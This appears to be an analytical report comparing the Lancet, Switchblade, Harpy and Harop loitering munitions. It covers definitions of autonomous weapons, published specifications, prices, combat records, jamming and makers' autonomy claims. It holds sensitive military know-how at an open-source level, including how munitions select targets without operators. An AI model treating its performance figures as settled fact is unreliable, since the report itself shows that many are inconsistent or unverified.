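# ZALA's Lancet compared with AeroVironment's Switchblade and IAI's Harpy and Harop

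## What are these weapons, and how far can they be compared?

A loitering munition is an uncrewed aircraft with a built-in warhead that can wait over an area before diving on a target. It can take off before a target has been found, whereas the crew of an ordinary missile usually needs to know where the target is before firing. Most loitering munitions blow up in the attack, which is why newspapers call them "kamikaze drones".

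Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), a state-owned company, began developing the Harpy in the 1980s to destroy air-defence radars. Some writers regard it as the first loitering munition, according to Watts and Bode's (2023) survey of 24 such weapons, *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue*. IAI started on the Harop in the late 1990s and unveiled it at an Indian air show in 2009. The Harop uses launch canisters and ground stations similar to the Harpy's, but it also has cameras and a two-way data link, so an operator can steer it at targets that emit no radio signal.

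The American company AeroVironment makes the Switchblade family. The Switchblade 300 fits in a backpack. According to the military news article *Weapons* (StrategyPage, 2021), its development goes back to 2006 and US troops tried it in Afghanistan in 2009. The Switchblade 600, announced in October 2020, is about nine times as heavy and carries an anti-armour warhead. ZALA Aero, a Russian drone maker within the Kalashnikov group, makes the Lancet. It first showed the Lancet-1 and the larger Lancet-3 at a Russian arms exhibition in 2019.

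### Terms and definitions

The crew launches the munition from a tube, a catapult or a canister on a truck. It then flies to an area and circles, using a sensor to find targets. The Harpy has an anti-radiation seeker, which homes in on a radar's radio signals. The Switchblades and Lancets use electro-optical guidance, which means steering by daylight or infrared camera, usually with video sent back to an operator.

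The next step is target selection, the decision to attack one object rather than another. Aided target recognition software suggests possible targets to an operator, who decides. Automatic target recognition software classifies objects in the sensor's view without an operator's help, but classifying a vehicle as a tank is not the same as deciding to attack it. ZALA calls the Lancet's guidance and target-recognition system IRRA.

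After a target is selected, target tracking (or lock-on) keeps the weapon aimed at it, and terminal guidance steers the weapon from the start of the attack to impact. A munition that does both by itself can look autonomous on video even though a person picked the target. Some weapons also have a wave-off, an operator's command that aborts an attack already begun. A wave-off needs a working radio link, so jamming (radio interference that cuts the operator's link or satellite navigation) can prevent it.

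Official definitions of an autonomous weapon system differ slightly. The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), defines it as one that "can select and engage targets" with no more input from an operator after someone has switched it on. Weapons with a supervisor who can step in but does not have to also count. A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage" individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, though it may find, track and home on those targets by itself.

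Because the wording shifts from "can" to "intended", a munition whose software is able to pick targets may still count as semi-autonomous if its users mean to pick the targets themselves. A particular formation of tanks counts as a "specific target group" but a model of tank does not, so an operator who sends a munition to attack any radar of a certain type has not selected a target in the directive's sense. IAI describes the Harpy as working in roughly this way.

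When a weapon has a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a briefing for members of the US Congress, uses the phrase more loosely, as another name for semi-autonomous weapons. These include "fire and forget" missiles, which complete the attack on their own after a person has identified the target. This definition is looser because an operator may select a whole group of targets at once.

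In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross defined autonomous weapons as those that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. A person activates the weapon, which then triggers a strike itself when its sensors detect something that fits a general target profile. The person does not choose the specific target or know exactly when and where the strike will fall. The Pentagon's definition largely agrees, but puts more emphasis on what the machine can do and less on what the user no longer knows.

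Neither has the force of an international agreement. *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* recounts that the original US definition, from 2012, spread widely in international debate because states had not agreed on a common one. The 2023 revision changed "human operator" to "operator", which makes little difference because its glossary still defines an operator as a person.

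The American directive may soon be replaced. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and required yearly reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the policy previously had no fixed revision cycle. In July, Tan (2026) argued for updating the definitions in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* and complained that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The 90 days ended on 3 September, but no replacement seems to have been published since, so the January 2023 wording is the latest available.

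### The published figures

A good starting point for comparison is the catalogue that two academics, Watts and Bode, published in April 2023 alongside a longer report on human control. They compiled it from makers' brochures, defence ministries' press releases, news reports, older weapons catalogues and social-media material, and they attach three warnings. First, public information has gaps, and they neither watched tests nor used the weapons, so they call the entries indicative. Second, "autonomy" is a contested and politicised word, and open-source information about it can be vague or contradictory. Third, they do not know the rules of engagement under which armies operate these weapons, so they cannot tell whether anyone has used a given automated feature. The first warning matters most for ranges and weights, because compiling makers' figures, however carefully, does not verify them.

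Several models have changed since. The main sources for the newer Switchblades are AeroVironment's press release *AV Unveils Next Generation of Switchblade® Loitering Munitions* (2025) and Overt Defense's trade-show report *AUSA 2025* (2025), which quotes AeroVironment staff. The evidence for the later Lancet is thinner and comes mainly from an undated profile on the trade site Army Technology. That profile combines the older Lancet-3's 12 kg weight and 40-minute endurance with a warhead of up to 5 kg, which Watts and Bode give for a later version, so its figures may not all describe one aircraft.

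In the table, (M) marks a figure that traces to the maker's publications or staff. Unmarked figures come from a US Army database, the trade press or Russian media, any of which may have taken them from the maker. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Weapon | Year first shown | Range | Endurance | Weight | Warhead | Sensor | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Development from 1980s | 200 km (M) | 9 hours (M) | 114 kg | High explosive (M) | Anti-radiation seeker (M) | Watts and Bode, 2023 |
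| Harop | 2009 | 200 km (M) | 9 hours (M) | 135 kg | High explosive (M) | Daylight and infrared cameras | Watts and Bode, 2023 |
| Switchblade 300 | 2011 | 10 km | 10 min | 2.5 kg | Anti-personnel | Video camera | Watts and Bode, 2023; sensor: StrategyPage, 2021; year: Overt Defense, 2025 |
| Switchblade 300 Block 20, new warhead option | 2025 | 25–30 km (M) | – | 3.3 kg (M) | Anti-personnel or anti-armour (M) | Panning camera (M) | AeroVironment, 2025; range and anti-personnel warhead: Overt Defense, 2025 |
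| Switchblade 600, first version | 2020 | 40 km (M) | 40 min (M) | 23 kg (M) | Anti-armour (M) | Daylight and infrared cameras (M) | Watts and Bode, 2023 |
| Switchblade 600 Block 2 | 2025 | Over 60 km; over 100 km with control handed on (M) | 20% longer than before (M) | – | Anti-armour, from the Javelin missile (M) | Day-and-night computer vision (M) | AeroVironment, 2025; range and warhead: Overt Defense, 2025 |
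| Lancet-1 | 2019 | – | 30 min (M) | 5 kg (M) | Explosive, 1 kg (M) | Video camera | Watts and Bode, 2023; sensor: StrategyPage, 2021 |
| Lancet-3 | 2019 | 40 km | 40 min (M) | 12 kg (M) | Explosive, 3 kg (M) | Video camera | Watts and Bode, 2023; range: Army Technology, undated |
| Later Lancet (Lancet-3M, or Item 51) | 2022 | – | 60 min | – | Explosive, 5 kg | Video camera | Watts and Bode, 2023, from Russian media |
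| Export system (Lancet-E) | 2024 | 70–80 km | – | – | – | Video and thermal cameras | Army Technology, undated |

These rows omit many related models. IAI also offers a Mini Harpy, which combines a radar seeker with cameras; a Harpy NG, with longer range and a seeker for more kinds of radar; a Maritime Harop; and the Green Dragon, a small Harop for infantry. In 2025 AeroVironment introduced the Switchblade 400, an anti-armour weapon of under 18 kg that one soldier can carry. Names like "Harpy" and "Lancet" are ambiguous without a version and a date. Watts and Bode give no separate range for the Harpy NG, and the 200 km on IAI's Harpy page could refer to the older or the newer aircraft.

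The range column is the least reliable part. IAI gives the Harop a range of 200 km and an endurance of nine hours, but at the top speed StrategyPage reports, 185 km/h, it would cover 200 km in about 65 minutes. So 200 km can hardly be the total distance it can fly. StrategyPage puts that distance at more than 1,000 km and the range of the line-of-sight control link at up to 150 km, or farther with another aircraft as a relay. IAI's figure is probably more like a limit on how far the aircraft can be from its operator.

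For the small weapons, flight time is the tighter limit, and every minute of travel reduces the time left to loiter. Overt Defense reported that AeroVironment's new Switchblade 400 reaches 65 km if it does no loitering. It reaches a target 35 km away in 20 minutes and can then loiter for 15; at 20 km, it arrives in 8 minutes and can loiter for about 27. A maker could truthfully advertise any of those three distances as the range. Army Technology measures the Lancet-E's range of 70 to 80 km from the line of engagement, so a munition launched from some way behind the front would have to fly farther than that.

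Even within one product line, the range figures are not quite consistent. Austin Johnson, a director at AeroVironment, told Overt Defense that Block 2 of the Switchblade 600 improved range and endurance by about 20 percent. Adding 20 percent to the 40 km in the 2021 datasheet gives 48 km, well short of "over 60". Either the first version already exceeded its datasheet range by then, or the two figures measure different things.

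The published weights are also hard to compare. ZALA's 12 kg for the Lancet is a take-off weight, which excludes the catapult and control station. AeroVironment's 3.3 kg for the Switchblade 300 Block 20 is for the "all-up round", meaning the complete munition as issued. For the original Switchblade 300, StrategyPage gives 1 kg for the aircraft and 5.5 kg with its container and controller, while Watts and Bode give 2.5 kg. Since 2.5 kg is 5.5 pounds, someone may have confused kilograms with pounds.

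Watts and Bode list only cameras as the Harop's sensors, yet they class the weapon as anti-radiation and cite analysts who describe it homing on radars. StrategyPage, too, describes a radar-homing mode alongside the remotely controlled one. The Harop certainly carries cameras, but it is harder to establish from published material how many of those in service also carry a radar seeker.

### Why the table is not a ranking

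Watts and Bode classify the 24 weapons in their study by purpose. The Harpy and Harop are anti-radiation systems, the Lancet-3 and Switchblade 600 are anti-armour, and the Switchblade 300 is anti-personnel. The Harpy's stated range is twenty times that of the first Switchblade 300, but it also weighs about 45 times as much, is launched from a canister on a truck, and can home only on targets that transmit. It would be no use to a patrol under machine-gun fire from a few kilometres away, just as the Switchblade would be no use to an air force trying to silence a radar 150 km away.

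The Lancet-3 and Switchblade 600 are the only pair that can sensibly be compared directly, because they belong to the same class and their first versions had the same endurance and, if Army Technology is right, the same range. However, the Switchblade 600 is almost twice as heavy, which makes it harder for a soldier to carry but may make it more effective against a tank.

The classes have started to overlap. The Harop's cameras let it attack targets other than radars. In 2025 AeroVironment offered an anti-armour warhead for the Switchblade 300, the smallest weapon compared here, so it no longer fits entirely in the anti-personnel class where Watts and Bode put it in 2023.

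### Prices

Published prices seldom give a reliable cost per weapon, which would help a buyer choose between one large munition and many small ones. Some contracts cover only munitions, while others include launchers, control stations, spare parts, training and years of support. Journalists sometimes calculate a price per weapon by dividing the total for such a package by the number of aircraft.

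The best-known price for the Harop may cover more than the aircraft. StrategyPage reports that India bought 110 of them in 2009 for about $910,000 each. The total is almost exactly $100 million, so the $910,000 looks much more like a round contract total divided by 110 than a price quoted for one aircraft. If so, it may include a share of the trucks, canisters and ground stations. It is also a 2009 export price, and would need adjusting before being compared with prices from the 2020s.

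In September 2022 the Pentagon announced a $2.2 million contract to supply the Switchblade 600 to Ukraine, but Watts and Bode found that the number of munitions was undisclosed, so the unit price cannot be calculated from the contract. Russia offers the Lancet-E for export as a set with a reconnaissance drone and two types of munition, according to Army Technology. The price of that set would be a poor guide to what one Lancet costs the Russian army, which buys from a domestic supplier and may already own the reconnaissance drones.

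A fair price comparison would need prices that cover the same items, in the same year, for the same kind of buyer. Otherwise, a claim that one of these weapons costs a tenth as much as another could greatly overstate or understate the difference.

### Two published verdicts

In October 2021 StrategyPage rated the Lancet below its foreign competitors, mainly because the Lancet cannot return and land. The article claimed that most Western models can, but it also described the Switchblade, an American weapon it held up as a success, as expendable and "used only once". By its own account, then, the supposed disadvantage separates the Lancet from the Harop and another Israeli munition, the SkyStriker, but not from the Switchblade.

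Recovery is an advantage for a large, expensive aircraft that may patrol for hours without finding a radar, but it matters less for a 12 kg munition that an army buys to use up. The article also treats the KUB-BLA, a different Kalashnikov munition, as a version of the Lancet, and misspells both the Lancet and its maker. More importantly, it predates the Lancet's extensive use in Ukraine, which began in 2022. It also predicted orders only from the Russian military. Russia has since offered an export version, but that does not show that it has sold any.

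In December 2024, the Russian news site www1.ru reported military commentator Yevgeny Damantsev's view that the Lancet-3 surpassed the Switchblade 600 "in all respects". The article compares figures only for range, 70 km for the Lancet-3 and 40 km for the Switchblade 600, a difference Damantsev attributed to the Lancet's larger battery. He also credited the Lancet with a wider choice of payloads, including sensors that would detect hidden vehicles by their magnetism or exhaust gases, but the article gives no example of anyone using such sensors.

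The specifications printed under the article give the Lancet-3 a top speed of 110 km/h and a flight time of up to 40 minutes, which allows a maximum distance of about 73 km. At top speed, a Lancet would reach a target 70 km away with less than two minutes left to loiter, making it in effect a slow missile. Army Technology gives the same speed and flight time but a range of 40 km, which would leave some 18 minutes for loitering and seems the better figure for a weapon normally described as a loitering munition. If AeroVironment's 40 km also allows for loitering, Damantsev compared the Lancet's maximum range with the Switchblade's working range. In any case, the two weapons had the same published endurance, so "all respects" was wrong on the figures then available.

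Ten months later AeroVironment presented Block 2, with a stated range of over 60 km. That is more than the Lancet-3's 40 km and close to the 70 km that Damantsev gave. If control is handed to a second operator farther forward, the company puts the range at over 100 km. That exceeds even the Lancet-E's 70 to 80 km and reverses Damantsev's ranking, which had the Lancet ahead.

A 20 percent increase on 40 minutes gives AeroVironment's Block 2 a flight time of 48 minutes. To cover 100 km in that time, it would have to average 125 km/h and would have no time left to wait for a target. Its longest range, like the Lancet's 70 km, therefore probably applies to a munition flying straight to a target whose position the crew already knows. Army Technology also mentions Item 53, a Lancet in development with folding wings and a launch container, but gives no range for it.

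## What has each weapon done in combat?

The Lancet has by far the fullest public combat record of these weapons, because its camera films each attack and Russian channels publish many of the videos. Nearly every figure for its success comes from people counting the attacks in those videos. Much less footage of the Switchblade, Harop and Harpy is public, but that does not mean they work any worse.

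### The Lancet in Syria and Ukraine

Russian forces tested an improved Lancet-3 in Syria in 2020, according to *Hit or Miss Russian Loitering Munition* (2022), a list by Oryx, whose open-source analysts log equipment losses from photographs and video. The Lancet reached Ukraine in summer 2022, and Russian crews used it much more from that October.

The Lancet has mainly been used against Ukrainian artillery. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans (2026), in *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike*, a study for the London think tank RUSI, explain that Ukraine's Western howitzers and rocket launchers had pushed Russian guns so far back that their laser-guided shells, with a range of 25 km, could no longer reach the Ukrainian guns. A ZALA Z-16 scout drone typically finds the target, relays the control signal to the Lancet and films the result. In Zvezda's September 2026 report *Дроноводы «Ланцетом» уничтожили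 технику ВСУ в зоне спецоперации*, the Russian defence ministry also describes a "free hunt", in which the operator searches an area through the Lancet's own camera.

By early March 2023 Oryx had counted 113 hits on Ukrainian vehicles and equipment, 41 misses and six hits on decoys. The list covers both the Lancet and the Kub, another Kalashnikov munition. In its individual entries, the Lancet has 110 hits and 33 misses, a success rate of 77%, while the Kub has three hits in ten. Almost half of all hits were on howitzers and rocket launchers. Of the ten tanks that Lancets hit, Oryx judged one destroyed and nine "struck", its label for targets without serious damage. Oryx then stopped counting misses, so its later lists cannot be used to calculate a success rate.

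The longest series of Lancet strike counts comes from LostArmour, a pro-Russian website that tracks Ukrainian losses. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans cite its figures of 777 strikes in 2023 and just over 1,800 in 2024, about 1,300 of them against artillery. The busiest month they describe, with 302 strikes, was May 2024, when Russia opened a new offensive in the Kharkiv region.

By January 2025, LostArmour had logged 2,806 Lancet attacks, according to www1.ru's *Lancet kamikaze drones successfully hit targets in 77% of cases* (2025). It listed 738 targets as destroyed and 1,444 as damaged, so about two-thirds of the successful attacks did not destroy the target. No footage confirmed the result of another 417 attacks, and the remaining 207, about 7%, were presumably misses.

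In October 2023 the same site had 667 videos, with 85% of targets destroyed or damaged and 7% missed, according to a press article quoted in Isegoria's *The Lancet loitering munition is a standout success for Russia*. By January 2025 the success rate had fallen to 78%, while the share of attacks with an unknown result had grown from 8% to 15% and the share of misses had hardly changed. Excluding attacks with unknown results, the January 2025 success rate would be 91%.

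ZALA's *From artillery to the navy* reports more than 4,000 Lancet uses and lists as destroyed over 1,070 towed howitzers, 500 tanks, 400 other armoured vehicles, 80 rocket launchers and 80 air-defence systems, a total of at least 2,130. LostArmour had recorded 738 targets destroyed after 2,806 uses, so even if each of the next 1,200 Lancets had destroyed its target, the total would be below 2,000. ZALA is almost certainly counting damaged equipment as destroyed. DefenseMirror's *Lancet Loitering Munitions Linked to More Than 4,000 Uses in Ukraine Conflict* (2025) attributed the same totals to open-source analysts that November, so it does not independently confirm them.

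### Why the videos overstate success

If jamming or an interceptor brings down a Lancet before it reaches its target, there is no strike to film, and the Russian side chooses which of the remaining videos to release. Oryx found that Russian channels had still uploaded some misses and even hits on obvious decoys. Ukrainian footage has the same bias. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian mid-range drones are consistently wiping out Russian air defences* (2026) analysed 365 Ukrainian strikes and warned that these were only the ones commanders considered safe to publish, most of them successful.

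Russian tactics make the problem worse. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans describe crews in 2024 launching Lancets at a target one after another until one hit. If three fail and only the fourth video appears, the public record shows one success in one attempt, although the true rate was one in four. *Ukraine's Barracuda USVs Survive Lancet Attack to Launch FPV Drone Strike* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) gives a Ukrainian account in which Russia used four Lancets to destroy a single drone boat in July 2026.

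Some writers mistake the number of Lancet videos for the number of Lancets launched. Teal Group's *Russian loitering munitions market* states that Russia had launched 662 Lancets through September 2023, which is almost exactly the number of videos LostArmour had at the time.

Counting shoot-downs alone could greatly lower the Lancet's success rate. Yuriy Sak, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, told Reuters that Ukrainian forces shot down at least one or two Lancets a day. LostArmour's 777 strikes in 2023 average about two a day. If Sak's rate held all year and none of the downed Lancets were in LostArmour's count, a success rate of 84% among published attacks would fall to 43% to 57% of launches. Sak had an obvious interest in giving a high number, but this estimate also leaves out Lancets lost to jamming or breakdown.

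LostArmour's figures can be roughly checked against an independent count from the fighting near Kharkiv. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans cite 108 published Lancet strikes in the region in May 2024. At LostArmour's usual success rate, those would have hit more than 80 targets. But Conflict Intelligence Team's *Restrictions on the use of Western weaponry on Russian soil* (2024) reports that the independent researcher Naalsio had confirmed only 29 pieces of equipment damaged or destroyed there by 28 May, at least 16 of them by Lancets. The two counts cover slightly different days, and LostArmour's may include targets other than equipment, but these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

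Real hits can also go unpublished because the crew lost the video feed or a commander withheld the footage. The published number of hits may therefore be too low, even though the published success rate is too high.

One of the few figures based on launches is far worse than any of these. In October 2026 Pavel Gubarev, a pro-Russian militant, wrote that a unit called Sparta had launched about 100 Lancets over three months and hit three targets: a self-propelled gun, a dugout and a kiosk. Safronov (2026) reports in *Russian Sparta Unit Used 100 Lancet UAVs, Hitting Only Three Targets* that Ukrainian air defence stopped most of the others, and that Russian troops shot down some by mistake. At the prices Gubarev gave, each target hit cost $1.2 million to $2.2 million in Lancets.

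Gubarev was criticizing the unit's commanders, whom he accused of wasting the drones while reporting successes to their superiors. The 3% figure is also a round number for a single unit, so it is a poor estimate for the Lancet in general.

### Did the Lancet change the fighting?

Kaushal and Cranny-Evans tested whether Russian guns fired less when Lancets were more active. Over about 130 weeks, they found weak negative correlations on three parts of the front, between −0.28 and −0.31, and considered chance an unlikely explanation. But two series that both drift over two and a half years can correlate without one affecting the other. When Kaushal and Cranny-Evans controlled for month and sector and looked for an effect one to three weeks later, the result was no longer statistically significant. They also concede that Russia may have used Lancets to make up for a shortage of shells.

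The Lancet has also changed how Ukrainian artillery crews work. Crews put up nets, built covered shelters, left their guns after firing and moved between hiding places. One artillery officer told Reuters in May 2024 that a second Lancet would follow the first, and a third ten minutes later. The precautions and repeated attacks slow a battery down even when every Lancet misses, and counts of destroyed guns don't measure that effect.

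### The Lancet in 2025 and 2026

Growth in the published count of Lancet uses seems to have slowed. The count rose from 2,806 in January 2025 to 4,000 that November, or roughly 120 a month, compared with 150 a month in 2024. Ukrainska Pravda's *A scalpel against air defences* (2026) still gave about 4,000 the following April, citing Russian open-source groups, though that figure may be out of date. Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology organisation, told the newspaper that interceptor drones were now bringing down both Lancets and the scout drones that guide them.

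ZALA has adapted the weapon in response, adding a thermal camera, a laser sensor that sets off the warhead before it reaches a protective net, and a system for evading interceptors. ZALA (2026) claimed strikes at more than 100 km in its February bulletin. In October it released footage of a hit on a T-72 tank near Kharkiv and credited the hit to a Lancet with the IRRA system, according to InoSMI's *Российские "Ланцеты" громят украинскую технику. Удары становятся все точнее* (2026). The footage shows the tank burning, but not how much the software contributed to the hit.

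### The Switchblade in Afghanistan and Ukraine

US special forces had already used the Switchblade against the Taliban by 2012, when accounts of its service often begin. The Los Angeles Times' *Military reportedly uses 'kamikaze drones' in battle* (2011) relayed a report that the military had secretly sent it to Afghanistan in 2010. The Army signed a contract for rapid delivery in July 2011 and the Marines began ordering it in 2012, according to the reference page *AeroVironment Switchblade*. War History Online's *Switchblade 300* gives an estimate of more than 4,000 sent to Afghanistan, but troops may not have fired them all.

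The United States began including Switchblades in its aid to Ukraine in March 2022 and had pledged more than 700 by July. Popular Science's *Everything to know about Switchblades, the attack drones the US gave Ukraine* describes footage, released by Ukraine's military in May 2022, of a Switchblade attacking a Russian tank crew on top of their tank. The Switchblade 300's fragmentation warhead could kill soldiers in the open but had little chance of stopping the tank. Ukrainska Pravda names the small warhead as a key drawback, along with poor manoeuvrability and limited supply.

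The larger 600 came later, under a US contract for Ukraine dating from September 2022. The following month, AeroVironment could make more than 2,000 a year and hoped to reach 6,000 within a few months, according to its *Switchblade kamikaze drone production to ramp up following Ukraine use* (2022). But warheads soon ran short, especially for the 600, Selinger (2023) reported from an investor call. Three years after the forecast, Losey (2025), in *AeroVironment eyes new factory, drone launches for Switchblade*, put output for the whole Switchblade family at around 500 a month, or 6,000 a year.

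Jamming was the other complaint, though much of the public evidence is second-hand. In September 2024 a pro-Russian channel showed a downed Switchblade 600 and claimed that Russian forces had intercepted several within a week. The channel inferred that satellite navigation had been jammed because the hull had no visible damage, according to DefenseMirror's *Aerovironment Switchblade-600 Drones Downed over Ukraine* (2024). A technical fault could also leave the hull undamaged. DefenseMirror's *Small American-made Drones Fail in Ukraine* describes similar problems with small American drones in general.

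AeroVironment changed the weapons in response to both complaints. To make the 600 harder to jam, it updated the software and improved training, according to DefenseMirror's *Precision in the Skies* (2024). Austin Johnson, the AeroVironment director, said the company had applied lessons about jamming to the 600's Block 2 and the new 400. The company itself paid for an armour-piercing warhead for the 300. Brian Young, who runs the Switchblade programme, told Losey that the original warhead had suited Iraq and Afghanistan better than a war with many armoured vehicles.

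The US Army's purchases are mixed evidence about the Switchblade. In April 2023 the Army declined to buy more Switchblade 300s, which DroneXL's *Why Are $400 Ukrainian Drones Beating $100,000 American Switchblades?* (2025) interprets as doubt about their value for money in a major war. In February 2026 it ordered $186 million worth of the 600 Block 2 and the armour-piercing 300, according to AeroVironment's *AV Receives $186 Million U.S. Army Delivery Order for Next-Generation Switchblade Systems* (2026).

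Another order, worth $51 million and partly for a foreign ally, followed in August. By then more than 20 US brigades had received the Switchblade 600, according to AeroVironment's *AV Receives $51 Million U.S. Army Order for Switchblade® 600 Loitering Munitions* (2026). Both announcements call the weapons "combat-proven" but give no number of launches or hits. The orders are good evidence that the Army wants the weapon, but not of its effect in battle.

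### The Harop and Harpy

Azerbaijan used the Harop in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016 against buses carrying Armenian soldiers and against a command post. *Precision in the Skies* also credits an Israeli Harop with destroying a Syrian air-defence vehicle in May 2018. Azerbaijan used the Harop again in the 2020 war, and Hikmet Hajiyev, an adviser to President Aliyev, praised its effectiveness. His government had bought the weapon and was winning the war with it, and his praise does not show how many Harops missed or were shot down by Armenian defenders.

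On 8 May 2025, during India's attack on Pakistan, Pakistan's military announced that it had brought down 25 Harops and admitted that another drone had struck a military site near Lahore, wounding four soldiers. India's defence ministry said that its forces had targeted air-defence radars and systems in several places and neutralised one at Lahore, but it did not name the weapon. The two accounts give different impressions of the Harop's performance, but both could be largely true, since an attacker can lose many munitions and still hit an important radar. The Harop's success rate cannot be calculated from these statements because Pakistan published no total for the Harops that India launched and India published no losses.

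The Harpy's combat record is much harder to establish. Watts and Bode list Israel, China, India, South Korea and Turkey as users, but this doesn't show that any of them has fired it in combat. *Precision in the Skies* names wars in which the Harop was used, but none for the Harpy NG. Footage would be of little help because the Harpy has no camera, so a successful attack would not leave the kind of video that made the Lancet famous.

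### Can the records be compared?

The weapons have faced very different opponents. In Afghanistan, Switchblades were used against the Taliban, who had no air defence comparable to Ukraine's. Lancets in Ukraine have to get past jamming, decoys, nets and interceptor drones. Azerbaijan and India used Harops against states with radars and missiles, often to attack those defences.

The information on each weapon also comes from different sources. A pro-Russian website counts Lancet videos, the US government and AeroVironment publish Switchblade deliveries and orders, and the governments involved describe Harop attacks. Ranking the weapons by success rate would require the number of launches, hits and losses for each against similar defences, and none of these sources provides all three.

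### Jamming and the case for putting more on board

A munition that loses satellite navigation to jamming needs another way to find its position. If it loses the operator's link in the last seconds, it needs its own target tracking and terminal guidance. The link is especially hard to keep at low altitude, where terrain and obstacles can also block the signal. Ukrainian makers of Lancet-like drones told Ukrainska Pravda that they were adding navigation modules to handle the loss of satellite navigation and camera-based guidance to handle the loss of the link.

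The older weapons already had some protection against electronic warfare. According to Warrior Maven's *Tank destroying Switchblade drone now more lethal multi domain*, a Switchblade operator picks a target on the video and the munition follows its pixels. This requires a radio link but no satellite navigation, so AeroVironment concentrated on updating the link. ZALA says its newer guidance helps against electronic warfare, and its *1,000 Lancets* reports that 10% of the first 1,000 published attacks used that guidance.

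Makers have more reason to let software choose the target when the link to the operator fails before the operator has found anything to attack. If the link fails in the final dive, the operator has already chosen the target, so software doesn't need to. One Ukrainian manufacturer told Ukrainska Pravda that the next step was to automate detection, identification and attack with minimal operator involvement.

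The Harpy has always been less exposed to this problem because its radar seeker can find a target without an operator's video link. IAI designed it that way decades before jamming in Ukraine pushed the makers of camera-guided munitions to rely less on such links.

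## What do the makers say their weapons can do without a human?

IAI, AeroVironment and ZALA all advertise autonomy, but they apply the word to different parts of an attack. An attack by a loitering munition has seven steps: flying to the area, searching it, recognising an object as a possible target, selecting it, approving the attack, tracking the target to impact and, if circumstances change, aborting. A maker can truthfully call its weapon autonomous even if the crew still performs six of the seven.

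The table shows who performs each step according to the weapon's maker, including what company staff have told journalists. "Weapon" means the munition performs the step by itself. A blank cell means the maker does not make clear who performs it. These claims are not evidence that the weapons work as described.

| Step | Harpy | Harop | Switchblade 300 | Switchblade 600 Block 2 | Lancet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
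| Fly to the area | Weapon | Weapon | Weapon, where the operator directs it | | Weapon or operator |
| Search | Weapon | Weapon or operator, depending on the text | Operator, by video | Weapon detects objects in view | Weapon |
| Recognise | Weapon | Weapon or operator, depending on the text | Operator; software as well since 2025 | Weapon | Weapon |
| Select | Weapon | Operator | Operator | | Operator; weapon in a version announced in 2023 |
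| Approve | Nobody | Operator | Operator, by arming it | | |
| Track to impact | Weapon | Weapon | Weapon | Weapon | Weapon |
| Abort | Weapon, if the radar switches off | Operator | Operator | Operator | |

Selecting a target is sometimes hard to distinguish from approving the attack. A Switchblade operator marks a target on the screen and must also arm the weapon, whereas IAI says the Harop's operator selects a target and attacks it, and doesn't mention two separate commands.

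The search row can also be misleading, because another aircraft often finds the target first, and the munition then has little need to search even if its software can. The crew of a Puma, AeroVironment's small reconnaissance drone, can send a target's location digitally to a Switchblade, and ZALA sells the Lancet-E together with a scout drone.

### The Harpy: matching radar signals

Before launch, the crew gives the Harpy an area to patrol and a set of radio frequencies to look for. The munition flies to the area, circles and compares the signals it receives with that set. Watts and Bode explain that it can home in on a matching transmitter and destroy it without immediate supervision. If the radar switches off during the dive, the Harpy breaks off and goes back to circling. The crew can also program the newer Harpy NG to attack a secondary target or ditch in a chosen area if it cannot find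 its assigned target.

People decide in advance what kind of signal a Harpy will look for and where, but they do not choose the individual radar and may not know that it exists. On its current product page, IAI advertises that crews can launch the Harpy "without prior intelligence on the target's location".

IAI is equally open about the absence of an operator. Its brochure *HARPY* (2025) calls the munition a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system" that "searches, identifies, acquires, attacks and destroys" enemy radars. Palladyne AI, an American company that also markets the weapon, lists it in its own *HARPY* as "fully autonomous" and able to "autonomously detect and strike" targets that transmit.

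Watts and Bode note that IAI at some point developed a data link for the Harpy so that an operator could designate targets remotely. Some upgraded Harpys may therefore allow a person to select the target, although the 2025 brochure does not mention the link and still describes the munition as "fire and forget".

Recognising a radar signal is simpler than recognising a target with camera software. A working radar can be detected by its transmissions, which are often recognisable, and the Harpy only needs to compare the signals it receives with those the crew specified. But a matching signal doesn't show what is next to the antenna, and the Harpy has no camera that would let anyone check.

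### The Harop: putting the operator back

IAI gave some of these steps back to a person when it designed the Harop. In Vayu Aerospace's *IAI's family of loitering attack systems*, an unnamed IAI source said the big difference from the Harpy was a camera in place of the radar seeker and "the insertion of a human operator in the attack loop". The operator decides when to attack and when to abort, while the Harop carries out some processes automatically. The source said the benefit was avoiding collateral damage.

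The source said the camera replaced the radar seeker, which counts against reports that the Harop carries both. Some analysts whom Watts and Bode cite go further than IAI and say the Harop attacks with no human intervention.

An earlier version of IAI's product page, which Watts and Bode quote, gives the clearest account of what the Harop does and what its operator does. According to the page, the Harop flies to a holding area by itself. The operator then directs it to the target area, selects a target from the video and orders the attack, after which the Harop tracks the target and dives on it.

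IAI's newer descriptions of the Harop are less clear about what it can do without a human. IAI's brochure *HAROP* (2025) describes the munition itself as seeking targets in a designated area, locating and identifying them, planning a route and pursuing the strike, and mentions the operator only in the next paragraph. IAI's current product page repeats the sentence about seeking and striking almost word for word but doesn't mention the operator, so a reader of that page alone could easily think the Harop attacks without one, as the Harpy does.

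The brochure lists "Autonomous platform operation" and "Man-in-the-loop attack" as separate highlights, which most naturally suggests that the aircraft flies itself and a person decides on the attack. But the main text says the Harop is "supervised" by mission control and "may be aborted if required", which could also describe a weapon that attacks unless someone stops it. IAI is more definite about the Harop's use at sea, saying that the crew can order or abort an attack in real time from a control shelter.

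The brochure also advertises immunity to satellite navigation jamming, but IAI does not explain what the munition does if the data link fails before the operator approves an attack.

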